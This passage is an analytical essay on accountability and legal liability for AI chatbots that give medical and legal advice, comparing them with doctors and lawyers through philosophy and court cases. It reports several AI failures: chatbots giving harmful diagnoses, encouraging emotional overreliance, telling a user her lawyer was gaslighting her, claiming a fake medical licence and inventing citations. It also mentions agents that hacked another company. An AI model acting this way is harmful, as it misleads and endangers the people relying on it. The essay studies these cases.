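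These results suggest that models can learn something more general than a list of approved answers. But the tests in *Teaching Claude Why* concerned blackmail and sabotage, and a model that passes them might still flatter a patient. Anthropic's Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as intended, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. One reason this can happen, according to OpenAI, is that a model may produce the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

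When a professional swears an oath, she tells the public what to expect of her and accepts the standard as her own. A published specification for an AI model can inform the public better than most oaths, because it is far more detailed and people can test models against it. OpenAI has released a set of scenarios for such tests. But publishing a specification doesn't make the model accept the standard as its own. If the document commits anyone, it commits the company that wrote it. Training might still give a model a stable disposition to be honest, and a patient could rely on that disposition if tests showed that it held up under pressure on medical questions.

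Oaths don't reliably shape conduct either. The specialists who took money from the maker of a drug they prescribed had professional duties to their patients, and the evidence suggests that such payments influence prescribing anyway. This is why medicine also uses disclosure rules and licensing bodies. An individual doctor can't relax the code of conduct that her licensing body applies to her, so a specification is a weaker constraint than that code if the company that wrote it can revise it alone. In the October 2026 revision of its specification, for instance, OpenAI let users override a rule about controlling the side effects of a model's actions, which nobody could override before.

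## Answerability: who can be asked to justify advice and be blamed for it

A licensing body's code of conduct matters because other people can hold a doctor to it. This accountability has five parts. An identifiable person gave the advice, other people can ask her for her reasons, and they can blame her if the reasons are bad. She also loses something if she makes a mistake, and someone does better afterwards.

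In the two-medicines case, the doctor usually supplies all five. Her name is on the prescription. The patient can ask why she thought the medicines were safe, and can blame her if she never looked them up. Patients may leave her practice, and in a bad case she may lose her licence. She will probably check that combination from then on. Medicine often falls short of this. In a large hospital the patient may never find out who made the decision, and colleagues may protect whoever did.

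With the chatbot, the five parts are scattered. The patient knows the product's name, but the answer depended on a model, a pharmacy's hidden instructions and perhaps a drug database, which may belong to three companies. By the time the patient complains, the provider may have replaced the model. However, the chat leaves an exact written record, whereas a patient and a doctor may remember their conversation differently.

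### Reasons and apologies on demand

A chatbot will give reasons at any hour, often at greater length than a busy doctor would. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, defines a person as morally answerable if others can sensibly ask her for the reasons that justified her conduct. Explaining what caused the conduct isn't enough, since an eyewitness can explain how an accident happened without answering for it. When a patient asks a chatbot why it called her medicines safe, the model generates a plausible justification, which may have little to do with how it produced the first answer.

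People, like chatbots, make up reasons for their advice afterwards, but a doctor is answerable for the reasons she gives. If she claims to have looked up the medicines that morning, the hospital may be able to check, and if she tells the next person something different, people will hold it against her. A chatbot could give two patients with the same complaint different explanations and suffer no consequences.

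Kiener adds that answering for a harm can involve not only explaining it but also acknowledging one's part, assuring the victim that one took care, or apologising. A chatbot can write all of this, but Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* gives one reason to think the words hollow. It says that AI systems "do not know from within" what responsibility means, in the English wording quoted by the National Catholic Reporter. A less contentious reason is that an apology normally carries a promise to do better, which a chatbot that doesn't learn from the conversation cannot keep.

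When a company corrects an error in its model, every later user gets the better answer, whereas a doctor who learns from a mistake protects only her own patients. An AI system with a conscientious provider could therefore be better at not repeating mistakes than the medical profession, where doctors at different practices can each make the same one. But the company first has to learn of the error and decide that it is worth fixing.

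### Accountability as a reason to believe

Accountability is useful to the patient before anything goes wrong as well. Suppose that looking up a combination takes a few minutes, which the doctor values at £5, and cuts her chance of a harmful error from 5% to 1%. Suppose also that patients trace one error in ten back to her, and that each traced error costs her an amount L in lost work and reputation. Looking the medicines up then saves her, on average,

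(0.05 − 0.01) × 0.1 × L = 0.004 L.

That is more than £5 whenever L is more than £1,250. A complaint could easily cost a doctor that much, so even a selfish doctor has a reason to check. The patient can work this out without knowing any pharmacology, which partly meets Hardwig's requirement of a good reason to believe that the expert has good reasons. However, the argument depends on the chance of discovery. If patients traced one error in a thousand, L would have to exceed £125,000.

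An AI provider that could lose customers over bad advice also has a reason to be careful, but it gains most by improving its answers to the most common questions, so an unusual combination of medicines may get little attention. Fear of a complaint gives a doctor a reason to look up the two medicines her own patient takes, which nobody at the company does.

One objection is that a reliable source, such as a thermometer, doesn't need the threat of blame. If tests show that a chatbot gets 99% of questions like the patient's right, and doctors who fear complaints get 97% right, the patient should prefer the chatbot's answer. Fear of complaints could even make a doctor's advice worse, by leading her to order needless tests or avoid giving a definite opinion.

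The objection is correct when the patient has those figures. Accountability is indirect evidence of accuracy, so it adds little for someone who already knows how accurate a source is. But laypeople rarely have figures for their own kind of question, and figures go out of date when a regulator issues a new warning or a company changes its model. Somebody has to want to keep the source accurate. This applies even to the thermometer, because its manufacturer would lose business if it sold bad ones.

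### The responsibility gap

If a chatbot cannot answer for its mistakes, it seems natural to blame the people who made it or put it to use. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that with machines that learn, this is often unfair. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, applied a similar argument to weapons that choose their own targets. Together they reason as follows:

1. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could control what happened.
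2. The makers and users of a learning machine cannot foresee or control what it will do in a particular case.
3. It makes no sense to blame the machine, because nobody can punish it.
4. When such a machine does harm, there may therefore be nobody whom it is fair to blame.

Matthias began with the example of a candle. If someone burns down his house with one, he is responsible, because everybody knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine that learns fits neither case, because its behaviour depends partly on what it has encountered since it left the factory. Matthias imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and the lift was learning by trial and error, as its designers intended.

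The third premise comes from Sparrow, who imagined a weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers trying to surrender. Its owners could damage or destroy it, but he held that this would be punishment only if the machine could suffer in a way that people took seriously, so that they would feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. He compared such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't control them but too young to answer for what they do.

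The second premise is only partly true of chatbots. Unlike the lift, a chatbot usually doesn't keep learning from each user, so the provider can test the same model that patients will consult. The provider still can't foresee each answer, but it can estimate how often the answers will be wrong. Matthias dismissed such estimates in a footnote, arguing that a statistic doesn't guarantee against errors and so doesn't help settle who is responsible.

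It seems that a provider can be blamed for a wrong answer even if it could not foresee that particular error. A drunk driver cannot foresee whom he will hit, but people blame him because he knew he was making an accident more likely. Suppose a provider knows that its model gets 3% of questions about medicines wrong, and offers it to pharmacy customers without a warning. If they ask 10,000 such questions a day, the provider can expect about 300 wrong answers daily, and it is responsible for taking that risk even though it can't predict which answers will be wrong.

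Both philosophers conceded part of this. Matthias allowed that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly warning of the dangers. Sparrow accepted that if a weapon's autonomy meant only that nobody could reliably predict its behaviour, the officer who deployed it would be like one who fires artillery knowing some shells will land off target. He thought the comparison didn't hold for weapons that really choose, and that blaming their programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. But a chatbot doesn't become responsible for itself as a grown child does, and its provider continues to run it and can alter or withdraw it at any time.

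The argument doesn't excuse a careless provider. If the provider was careful, the patient may have nobody to blame, but the same is true when a careful doctor relies on a reference work that is wrong. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) concludes more generally that the difficulty lies in how people think about responsibility rather than in any advanced technology.

### Too many people to ask

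Kiener argues that someone can be responsible for a harm even when nobody is to blame for it. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to shrug the death off as bad luck. Kiener holds that people owe an answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did everything they should have. The driver's answer may be only that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control, but the child's parents are entitled to hear it from him.

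The philosopher David Shoemaker, by contrast, holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and the accident doesn't reflect the driver's judgment. On Kiener's view, though, the careful doctor whose reference work was faulty still owes her patient an explanation, as most patients would expect.

Kiener finds that when a driverless vehicle kills someone, many people are in the position a driver would have held, including software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users. He concludes that responsibility for harm caused by AI is abundant rather than missing, and that the difficulty is how to deal with so much of it. For the wrong answer about the medicines, the people in that position might include those who rated the model's answers in training and whoever wrote the pharmacy's instructions.

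Large organisations have long had this problem. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap reduces either to the problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible, or to the question of whether a group can be responsible as a group. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke looks to the military chain of command to solve the problem for autonomous weapons. A hospital also has a hierarchy, and a patient whose doctor has moved abroad can still complain to the hospital.

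The comparison works well for a chatbot that one company builds and runs, but less well when the model's developer, the pharmacy chain and the database's supplier are separate businesses. No one has authority over all three, and each can blame the other two.

One remedy is "blank check" responsibility, which Champagne and Tonkens propose in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. A person of sufficiently high standing volunteers in advance to accept responsibility for whatever autonomous machines do. A pharmacy chain's chief pharmacist, for example, could accept responsibility for its chatbot's answers.

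Blame requires a fault, so an executive can't make herself blameworthy just by signing a statement that accepts blame for her company's medical chatbot. She is to blame if she released the chatbot knowing it was untested, whether or not she signed. If she took every reasonable care, blaming her would be unfair even though she had agreed to it. But she can commit to investigating complaints, explaining what went wrong and seeing that the company compensates people. That would give patients somebody to ask and give her a strong reason to demand better tests before she signed.

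### Blame for the doctor who approves the answer

In much of medicine, doctors already have to take responsibility for any AI advice they pass on. Daily Baltic's *Patients trust AI health advice but expect doctors to take responsibility* (2026) summarises a commentary by Kristjan Port of the Estonian broadcaster ERR, who points out that doctors use chatbots too. OpenEvidence, which offers a chatbot for clinicians, says that about two-thirds of American doctors use it and that 60% of searches on its platform relate to clinical decisions. Port asks how much of a decision a doctor must be able to explain before others can hold her responsible for it.

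The doctor can explain a good deal about the two medicines because she knows some pharmacology and can consult a reference work. She can explain less about a program that predicts which patients will develop dementia. Buhr, Onder and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence in the Doctor-Patient Relationship*, describe a "reliability gap" in which neither the doctor nor the patient can independently verify how reliable the system is. The patient then depends on the doctor to vouch for it. Buhr and colleagues argue that the more opaque and autonomous the system is, the more the patient has to trust the doctor, and that this threatens to overburden the doctor.

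Sparrow saw the same difficulty in fighter aircraft. If an AI system labels the objects on a pilot's display as friend or foe, the pilot still decides whether to fire, but he has no time to check the labels. He has little control over the decision if everything he knows comes from the system.

Time can be as scarce in a clinic. Suppose a hospital asks a doctor to approve 60 AI-drafted replies to patients an hour, that 2% of the drafts contain a serious error, and that a proper check takes five minutes. She can check 12 of them. Even if she catches every error in those 12, the other 48 will contain, on average,

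48 × 0.02 ≈ 1

serious error, which goes out under her name every hour. Blaming her would be convenient for the hospital and the provider, but neither gave her the means to prevent it. If she had plenty of time and approved the drafts without reading them, she would deserve the blame.

Matthias thought that supervision could not close the gap. One of his examples was a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. He argued that if an expert could check every diagnosis, nobody would need the program. This overstates the problem, because checking a diagnosis may be much quicker than making one. But hospitals buy such systems partly to save experts' time, and saving more of that time leaves less of it for checking.

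### Legal personhood for AI

Some people propose making the AI system a legal person, as companies already are, so that it could own property and owe debts. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, a speech to AI scientists and others on 30 October, Pope Leo XIV (2026) said that machines are tools, not persons, and warned that legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. He feared "leaving those who suffer harm to confront a faceless entity", in the English text quoted in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He called for clear ways to examine decisions about AI, challenge them and remedy any harm. A year earlier he had written that responsibility begins with those who develop, manage and oversee AI systems and that users share in it, according to Catholic News Agency's *AI developers, users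 share responsibility to promote good of humanity* (2025).

Making chatbots legal persons could let companies avoid responsibility for the advice their chatbots give. For example, a pharmacy chain might register its chatbot as a person with only £1,000 in assets. If the chatbot's advice damaged a patient's kidneys, the patient would have a claim against the chatbot, and the chain could deny responsibility. Companies can already do something similar with a subsidiary that owns almost nothing. A law could require the chatbot to carry insurance and keep the chain responsible as well, but then it is unclear what the patient would gain from the chatbot being a legal person.

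Some philosophers are more willing to treat machines as responsible parties. Sparrow credits Daniel Dennett with the most serious case he knew for the view that machines could be morally responsible. David Gunkel, as reported by Buhr and colleagues, argues that the line between things and persons is blurring because AI systems increasingly act on their own and with moral consequences. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* addresses the objection that nobody would be an appropriate subject of punishment, and defends punishing the robots themselves.

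Courts fine companies and people blame them, although a company feels nothing. A fine can change what a company does because it reaches owners and managers who would rather keep the money. The example of companies therefore gives these philosophers less support than it seems to against Sparrow's demand for suffering. A fine on a chatbot would work only if it reached the chatbot's provider in the same way. Retraining the chatbot would not punish it, any more than recalibrating punishes a thermometer, though retraining might well improve its answers.

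Sparrow's argument allows for a machine that could suffer, though he doubted there would ever be one. He held that such a machine would be a full moral person and that people would be responsible for how they treated it. The Pope's warning would need an exception for this machine, since calling it a tool would be unjust. Its provider would still have to answer for having it give medical advice, just as a hospital answers for hiring a doctor it knows to be incompetent.

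## Liability: what the law does when advice causes harm

A patient whose kidneys fail after a wrong answer about two medicines will need money to cover treatment and lost wages. Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone for harm. The rules for when a doctor or lawyer has that duty are fairly settled, but courts are only now deciding how far it applies to AI providers.

### Suing a doctor

A doctor needs a licence to practise, and patients can sue her for malpractice, which is negligence by a professional. In the United States and Britain, the patient has to prove four things:

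- **Duty:** the doctor owed the patient care, normally because she had taken them on as a patient.
- **Breach:** she fell below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor.
- **Causation:** her carelessness caused the injury.
- **Damage:** the patient suffered a loss that money can compensate.

The law requires competence rather than correct answers, so a doctor who relied on a current reference work that turned out to be wrong has probably not breached her duty.

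A patient's claim can fail even if the doctor was careless, because the patient has to show that the doctor's mistake more likely than not caused the injury. Suppose a doctor carelessly prescribes two medicines together, which raises the risk of kidney damage from 3 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000. The combination then causes two of every five injuries among patients who take both, so the chance that it caused any one patient's injury is 40%. With no other evidence, the claim fails. If the combination raised the risk to 9 in 1,000, the chance would be 6/9, or about 67%, and the claim could succeed.

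Doctors usually carry malpractice insurance or work for a hospital that covers them, so a patient who wins a lawsuit can expect to collect the money. A licensing board can also restrict a doctor's practice or take away her licence, even if no patient has been injured.

These remedies often fail. The Harvard Medical Practice Study reviewed about 30,000 patient records from 1984 at New York hospitals. It identified 280 patients injured by negligence, only eight of whom had filed a malpractice claim. Adjusted to represent the whole state, that is about 1.5%, and fewer still would have received any money. The figure is old, but a later study in Utah and Colorado found that 97% of negligently injured patients had not sued. Some patients never learn that a mistake caused their injury, and others have losses too small to interest a lawyer.

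Such low claim rates also weaken the doctor's incentive to be careful. If only 1.5% of errors led to a claim, rather than the 10% assumed earlier, looking up the medicines would be worthwhile only if a claim cost her more than about £8,300, instead of £1,250. Insurance pays most of the damages, so much of that cost would have to come from lost time, stress and harm to her reputation.

### Medical advice from a chatbot

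Someone harmed by a chatbot's advice has no licensed adviser to sue, and the chatbot is not a legal person and owns nothing, so the claim has to be against a company. In July 2026, Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, brought such a claim against OpenAI in a San Francisco court.

ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, a law firm's summary of the case, describes Winters's allegations. He says that, starting in June 2024, ChatGPT diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure. It gave him a "personalized recovery plan" and repeatedly assured him that his symptoms, including dizziness and groin tenderness, were not serious. It also drew on his religious beliefs in ways that strengthened his trust. In July 2025 he nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. He says his doctors blamed long periods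 of immobility from following the chatbot's advice.

OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026).

Most of Winters's eight claims rest on one of three grounds. The first is ordinary negligence, which requires him to show that OpenAI was careless. He argues that the company knew of the danger, because it had acknowledged a risk of "emotional overreliance" in a document on the model that it published before his injury. The second is strict product liability, under which a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. The third is that OpenAI practised medicine without a licence. Winters is also suing Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally for failing to oversee safety.

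Under product liability, an injured person does not have to prove carelessness, but American courts have been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had identified using an encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. The court suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product.

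A federal judge in Florida made a similar distinction in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a 14-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. She allowed product liability claims to go forward if they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The company reportedly settled with the boy's family and four others in January 2026, before the case reached a verdict.

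Winters's complaint fits this distinction because he objects both to the wrong diagnosis and to the way OpenAI built the system. He alleges that the system compiled a psychological profile to keep him engaged and that its safety warnings faded as the conversations went on. A court could treat both as design defects without holding that every false sentence is one.

The licensing claim has its own weakness, because practising without a licence is unlawful but doesn't prove that the advice was careless. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient said an unlicensed chiropractor had paralysed her, and New York's highest court held that she still had to show that he lacked the skill of a competent practitioner. New York's legislature later changed the rule for people who practise medicine without authority, so that courts presume negligence from the missing licence unless the defendant disproves it.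 A similar rule in California would help Winters.

Causation may be easier to investigate than in many malpractice cases, because the chats record what ChatGPT told him and when. OpenAI can still argue that he should have seen a doctor sooner. In California, a jury that agreed could reduce his damages in proportion to his share of the fault.

Besides money, he wants the court to make ChatGPT end conversations automatically in medical emergencies and refuse to diagnose illness. He also wants OpenAI to destroy GPT-4o, the model he used, or stop offering it, which is the nearest equivalent to a doctor losing her licence.

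Another suit, *Turner-Scott v. OpenAI*, is closer to the two-medicines case. According to ArentFox Schiff, it concerns Sam Nelson, a California student who died after ChatGPT gave him information about doses and drug interactions. The suit also accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without authority.

### Legal advice and the question of intent

In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI* (2026), an American insurer is suing over consequences it says it had to deal with after someone else took the chatbot's advice.

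Graciela Dela Torre sued Nippon Life over disability benefits and settled in January 2024, giving up any further claims. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he told her it was impossible. The insurer alleges that she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT, asked whether he was gaslighting her, and was told that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and, according to the insurer, used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case, 21 further motions, and dozens of filings in a second lawsuit. One filing cited a court decision that Nippon Life says does not exist. The judge refused to reopen the first case, saying that second thoughts about a settlement were not a valid reason.

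Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Illinois in March 2026, accusing it of interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre abuse the legal process, and practising law without a licence. Nippon Life wants $300,000 for its legal costs and other losses, and $10 million in punitive damages.

To prove interference with a contract under Illinois law, Nippon Life has to show that OpenAI knew about the settlement and intentionally induced Dela Torre to break it. In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, quotes the company's argument that ChatGPT "does not and cannot have the requisite level of knowledge and intent". OpenAI says ChatGPT finds patterns in a user's text and predicts a suitable sequence of words, and so cannot knowingly induce anyone to do anything.

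Nippon Life's main reply is that OpenAI's intent is what matters. It argues that if ChatGPT is only a tool, the company that makes it is responsible for it. It alleges that OpenAI showed its intent by training the model to keep users engaged, and that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors conversations.

Nippon Life also argues that AI systems behave as if they had intentions. It cites two legal scholars who found that AI agents persist, adapt and plan without human correction, which courts have traditionally treated as signs of intent in people. OpenAI answers that persistence isn't enough to show intent and that the question is whether the system "desired" the outcome. Nippon Life has also pointed to OpenAI's report on a swarm of its AI agents that hacked into another company, Hugging Face. In it, OpenAI described the agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal and discussed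 what they knew.

That last argument shows that OpenAI uses mental language when it is convenient, as engineers do when they say a thermostat "wants" the room warmer. The argument doesn't settle what the law should count as intent, just as philosophers' disagreements about assertion don't settle whether a chatbot means what it says.

The claim about OpenAI's own intent avoids that problem but needs a good deal of evidence. Showing that OpenAI wanted customers to keep chatting would not by itself show that it wanted one of them to break a settlement. Automated monitoring of millions of conversations also doesn't obviously mean that anyone at OpenAI knew the settlement existed. This kind of claim suits human advisers better, because a human lawyer who had read the agreement and drafted the motion would have known about the settlement.

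OpenAI's argument about intent would not help it much against Winters. Neither negligence nor product liability requires intent to harm, and calling ChatGPT a tool draws attention to its designer. A provider can therefore owe compensation for building a chatbot badly, even if it argues that the chatbot understands nothing.

On the licensing claim against OpenAI, Kalish argues that a friend without a licence who gave Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken the law. Illinois lets people represent themselves, but they may not have an unlicensed person do legal work for them. OpenAI replies that she was entitled to use ChatGPT as a tool for representing herself. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* quotes the company's statement that ChatGPT "is not a person" and neither has nor uses any legal skill. OpenAI also praises the chatbot for widening access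 to justice. Kalish thinks these positions conflict, though a book of standard legal forms also widens access to justice without practising law. Unlike a chatbot, however, a book can't read a lawyer's letter and tell his client that he is manipulating her.

The insurer may have chosen the wrong statute as well. A 1917 Illinois law bars corporations from providing legal services, but Nippon Life relied on an older law written for unlicensed individuals. The judge had not ruled on OpenAI's request to dismiss the case by 9 October 2026, when Kalish wrote.

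### Chatbots that claim to be doctors

A state can act before anyone is hurt. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) asks a court to stop Character Technologies from practising medicine unlawfully. The company runs Character.AI, where users can create chatbot characters and talk to those made by others.

A state investigator found a character called Emilie, described on the site as a doctor of psychiatry. He told it that he felt sad, empty and tired. The state alleges that Emilie mentioned depression, offered to book an assessment, and said that as a doctor it could judge whether medication might help. When the investigator asked whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania, Emilie allegedly said yes and gave him a licence number, which was invalid. Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by mid-April 2026.

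Pennsylvania's medical law forbids people to present themselves as doctors without a licence, even if their advice is good. The state doesn't have to identify an injured patient, which removes the hardest parts of a malpractice claim. But the law provides no compensation in this proceeding, and an order would only stop the conduct. Governor Shapiro's administration has also set up a hotline and an online form for complaints about chatbots that may be practising a profession without a licence. Licensing boards have long handled such complaints about human professionals.

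Character Technologies responds that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer. The law firm Dechert summarises the company's argument this way: a user who has been told a conversation is fiction cannot reasonably rely on it. That argument is reasonable for someone chatting with a vampire character, but weaker for someone with symptoms of depression who asks a doctor character directly whether it is real and receives a licence number.

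Several states have passed laws specifically about AI. Nevada, Illinois and Tennessee restrict its use in providing mental health services. California forbids AI systems to suggest that a licensed professional is giving the advice, and its authorities say that only humans can hold a medical licence there, according to Alston & Bird (2026), another law firm. These laws prevent a patient from mistaking a chatbot for a doctor, but a provider can comply with a ban on false titles and still give terrible advice about the medicines.

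### What disclaimers and terms of use can do

Almost every chatbot comes with a warning that it can make mistakes. Its terms of use usually add that customers should not rely on it in place of professional advice, and often cap the damages customers can claim or send disputes to private arbitration. In October 2025, OpenAI told users not to use its services for advice that requires a licence without "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional" (quoted in AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation*). This rule applies to customers and doesn't by itself stop the model from answering them.

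Nippon Life treats the change to OpenAI's terms as evidence that the company had previously allowed its chatbot to give legal advice. This argument deserves some caution, because companies would have a reason not to improve their terms if courts always treated improvements as admissions of fault.

Warnings can defeat a claim by showing that a user had no good reason to believe the answer. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), ChatGPT had given a journalist false information that a radio host was accused of embezzling money. A Georgia judge ruled against the host's libel claim, partly because of OpenAI's warnings and partly because the journalist had not believed the answer. Unlike the journalist, a patient who took both pills did believe the AI's answer, and may never have read the terms.

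Terms of use also bind only the people who agree to them. Nippon Life never agreed to OpenAI's terms for Dela Torre's chats, and neither did the state of Pennsylvania. Even when a customer has agreed, courts often refuse to enforce a waiver of liability for physical injury. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a hospital had required a patient to waive his right to sue for negligence before admitting him. California's supreme court held the waiver invalid because people who need treatment have little choice but to sign. British law prevents businesses from excluding liability to consumers for death or injury caused by the business's negligence.

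A chatbot's provider can argue that nobody has to use a chatbot, whereas a sick person has to use a hospital. That argument will be less convincing for patients who cannot afford a doctor. Dechert reports that New York's senate passed a bill in May 2026 that would prevent operators from escaping liability by telling users that they were talking to a chatbot. The state's lower house still had to vote on it.

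Businesses that offer customers a chatbot have a harder time denying responsibility for its answers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had misinformed a man about discounts for bereaved travellers. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and pointed out that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website. A Canadian tribunal rejected both arguments and awarded him about C$650 in damages. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. By the same reasoning, a pharmacy chain could not easily defend its chatbot's wrong answer by pointing to a leaflet that had the right one.

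### The new European rules

The European Union is about to make such claims easier. Directive 2024/2853 replaces a product liability law from 1985 and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software, even if people only use it over the internet. The injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

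A patient with no access to the company's files would find it very difficult to prove that a language model was defective. The directive therefore requires a company to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has presented enough to make the claim plausible, although courts must protect trade secrets. In the case of the two medicines, the company might have to disclose the chatbot's system message and its results on tests about drug interactions.

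Courts must also presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence it has a duty to disclose.
- The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.
- Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

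The company can try to disprove the defect, but it cannot exclude liability in its terms of use, and a warning doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe. If the model's developer and the pharmacy chain are both liable for the same damage, the patient can claim the full amount from either and leave them to divide the cost, so spreading responsibility across several companies doesn't reduce what the patient can claim.

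The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so someone who lost money by following a chatbot's legal advice would have to rely on contract law or prove fault under national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025. Models on the market before the deadline stay under the old law unless a later update changes them substantially.

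Whether the new rules cover a chatbot's advice is uncertain, largely because of the EU Court of Justice's *Krone* judgment (2021). An Austrian newspaper had printed a column recommending grated horseradish for rheumatic pain, which mistakenly gave the application time as two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader left some on her ankle for about three hours, suffered a toxic skin reaction and claimed €4,400. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the wrong advice was a service and had nothing to do with the characteristics of the printed paper. She could still try to prove fault under national law.

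The new directive keeps part of this distinction. One recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret the rules, states that information is not a product and that the rules shouldn't apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. But the same recital lists AI systems as software and says their providers should count as manufacturers.

A chatbot's answer about the medicines is information, but the chatbot itself is clearly a product. OpenAI or the pharmacy could argue that the answer is like the newspaper column, because the software ran normally and only the content was wrong. It would be odd if a newspaper escaped strict liability for the horseradish advice but the company behind a chatbot that accurately quoted the same column did not.

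The patient could reply that the chatbot composed its answer itself, whereas the newspaper only printed a columnist's words. Producing answers is the software's function, so a dangerous answer is a malfunction. Much safety-critical software produces only information. If output never counted as a defect, product liability would be of little use against a program that wrongly tells a doctor that a scan shows no tumour.

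The patient's argument seems stronger when the chatbot generated the mistake, for example by confusing two drug names or ignoring the kidney disease that the patient had mentioned, than when it accurately repeated a source that was wrong. Even if the directive applies, a court would have to decide how safe a person is entitled to expect the answers to be. One error in a million might not make a chatbot defective, but a tendency to miss a well-known drug interaction probably would. National courts will have to address these questions first, and the Court of Justice will probably settle them.

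### Professionals who pass on AI errors

The law is much clearer when a professional repeats an AI system's mistake. A doctor who relies on a chatbot when she tells a patient that the medicines are safe owes the same duty of care as she would without it. ArentFox Schiff warns that doctors who "rubber stamp" an AI system's assessments could be liable for negligence, and that institutions which authorise such tools must supervise them. The doctor may be able to recover some of the damages from the AI provider if their contract allows it, but the patient doesn't have to wait for them to settle that.

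Courts have been equally strict with lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. The lawyers had submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and they defended those decisions when challenged.

In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), opponents challenged a Minnesota law banning certain deepfakes (realistic fake videos or recordings) made to influence elections. The state's attorney general submitted an expert statement from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. Hancock had used GPT-4o to help draft the statement, which cited two academic articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. He explained that he had probably left notes to himself to add citations, and that the model had filled them in.

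Judge Laura Provinzino accepted that Hancock was a qualified expert and didn't object to his using AI for research. But he had signed the statement under penalty of perjury without checking it, and she wrote that the fake citations destroyed his credibility with the court. She excluded the whole statement without requiring proof that the errors had caused any damage, and she refused to let the attorney general replace it with a corrected one. She also told lawyers that they may need to ask their expert witnesses whether they used AI and how they checked what it wrote.

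## Judging a source from outside: credentials, agreement and track record

Hancock had excellent credentials, but two of the articles he cited did not exist. Laypeople need a way to choose between sources before anyone is harmed. Suppose a doctor says that two medicines are safe together and a chatbot says they are dangerous. The patient doesn't have time to learn pharmacology, but may be able to tell which source is more likely to be right.

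Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson could use when experts disagree:

- **Arguments:** how well each expert supports her own view and answers the other's.
- **Agreement:** whether other experts take the same side.
- **Credentials:** how people who know the field rate each expert, including through degrees and licences.
- **Interests:** whether either expert has something to gain from one answer.
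- **Track record:** how often each has been right before.

Goldman was replying to Hardwig, who had called laypeople's trust in experts at least partly blind. Goldman accepted that the patient lacks the doctor's reasons, but thought the patient could have separate reasons to believe that one expert's reasons are better than another's. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that laypeople in such cases can reliably get from uncertainty to a better justified judgement.

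Bell applies Goldman's approach to the choice between two AI systems, which the philosopher Rico Hauswald calls the "subject/2-AI" problem. Bell argues that agreement, interests and track record still count, because they bear on whether a source is likely to be correct. A source can have a good track record without having beliefs or intentions.

### Arguments and fluency

Laypeople can rarely judge an expert's arguments directly, because only other experts can tell whether most of the premises are true. But a layperson might notice that one expert answers every objection while her opponent leaves several unanswered. Goldman thought this was some evidence that she knows more. Quick, smooth replies might also suggest that she has already considered the objections. He called these signs "problematic indicators", though, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed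 than they are.

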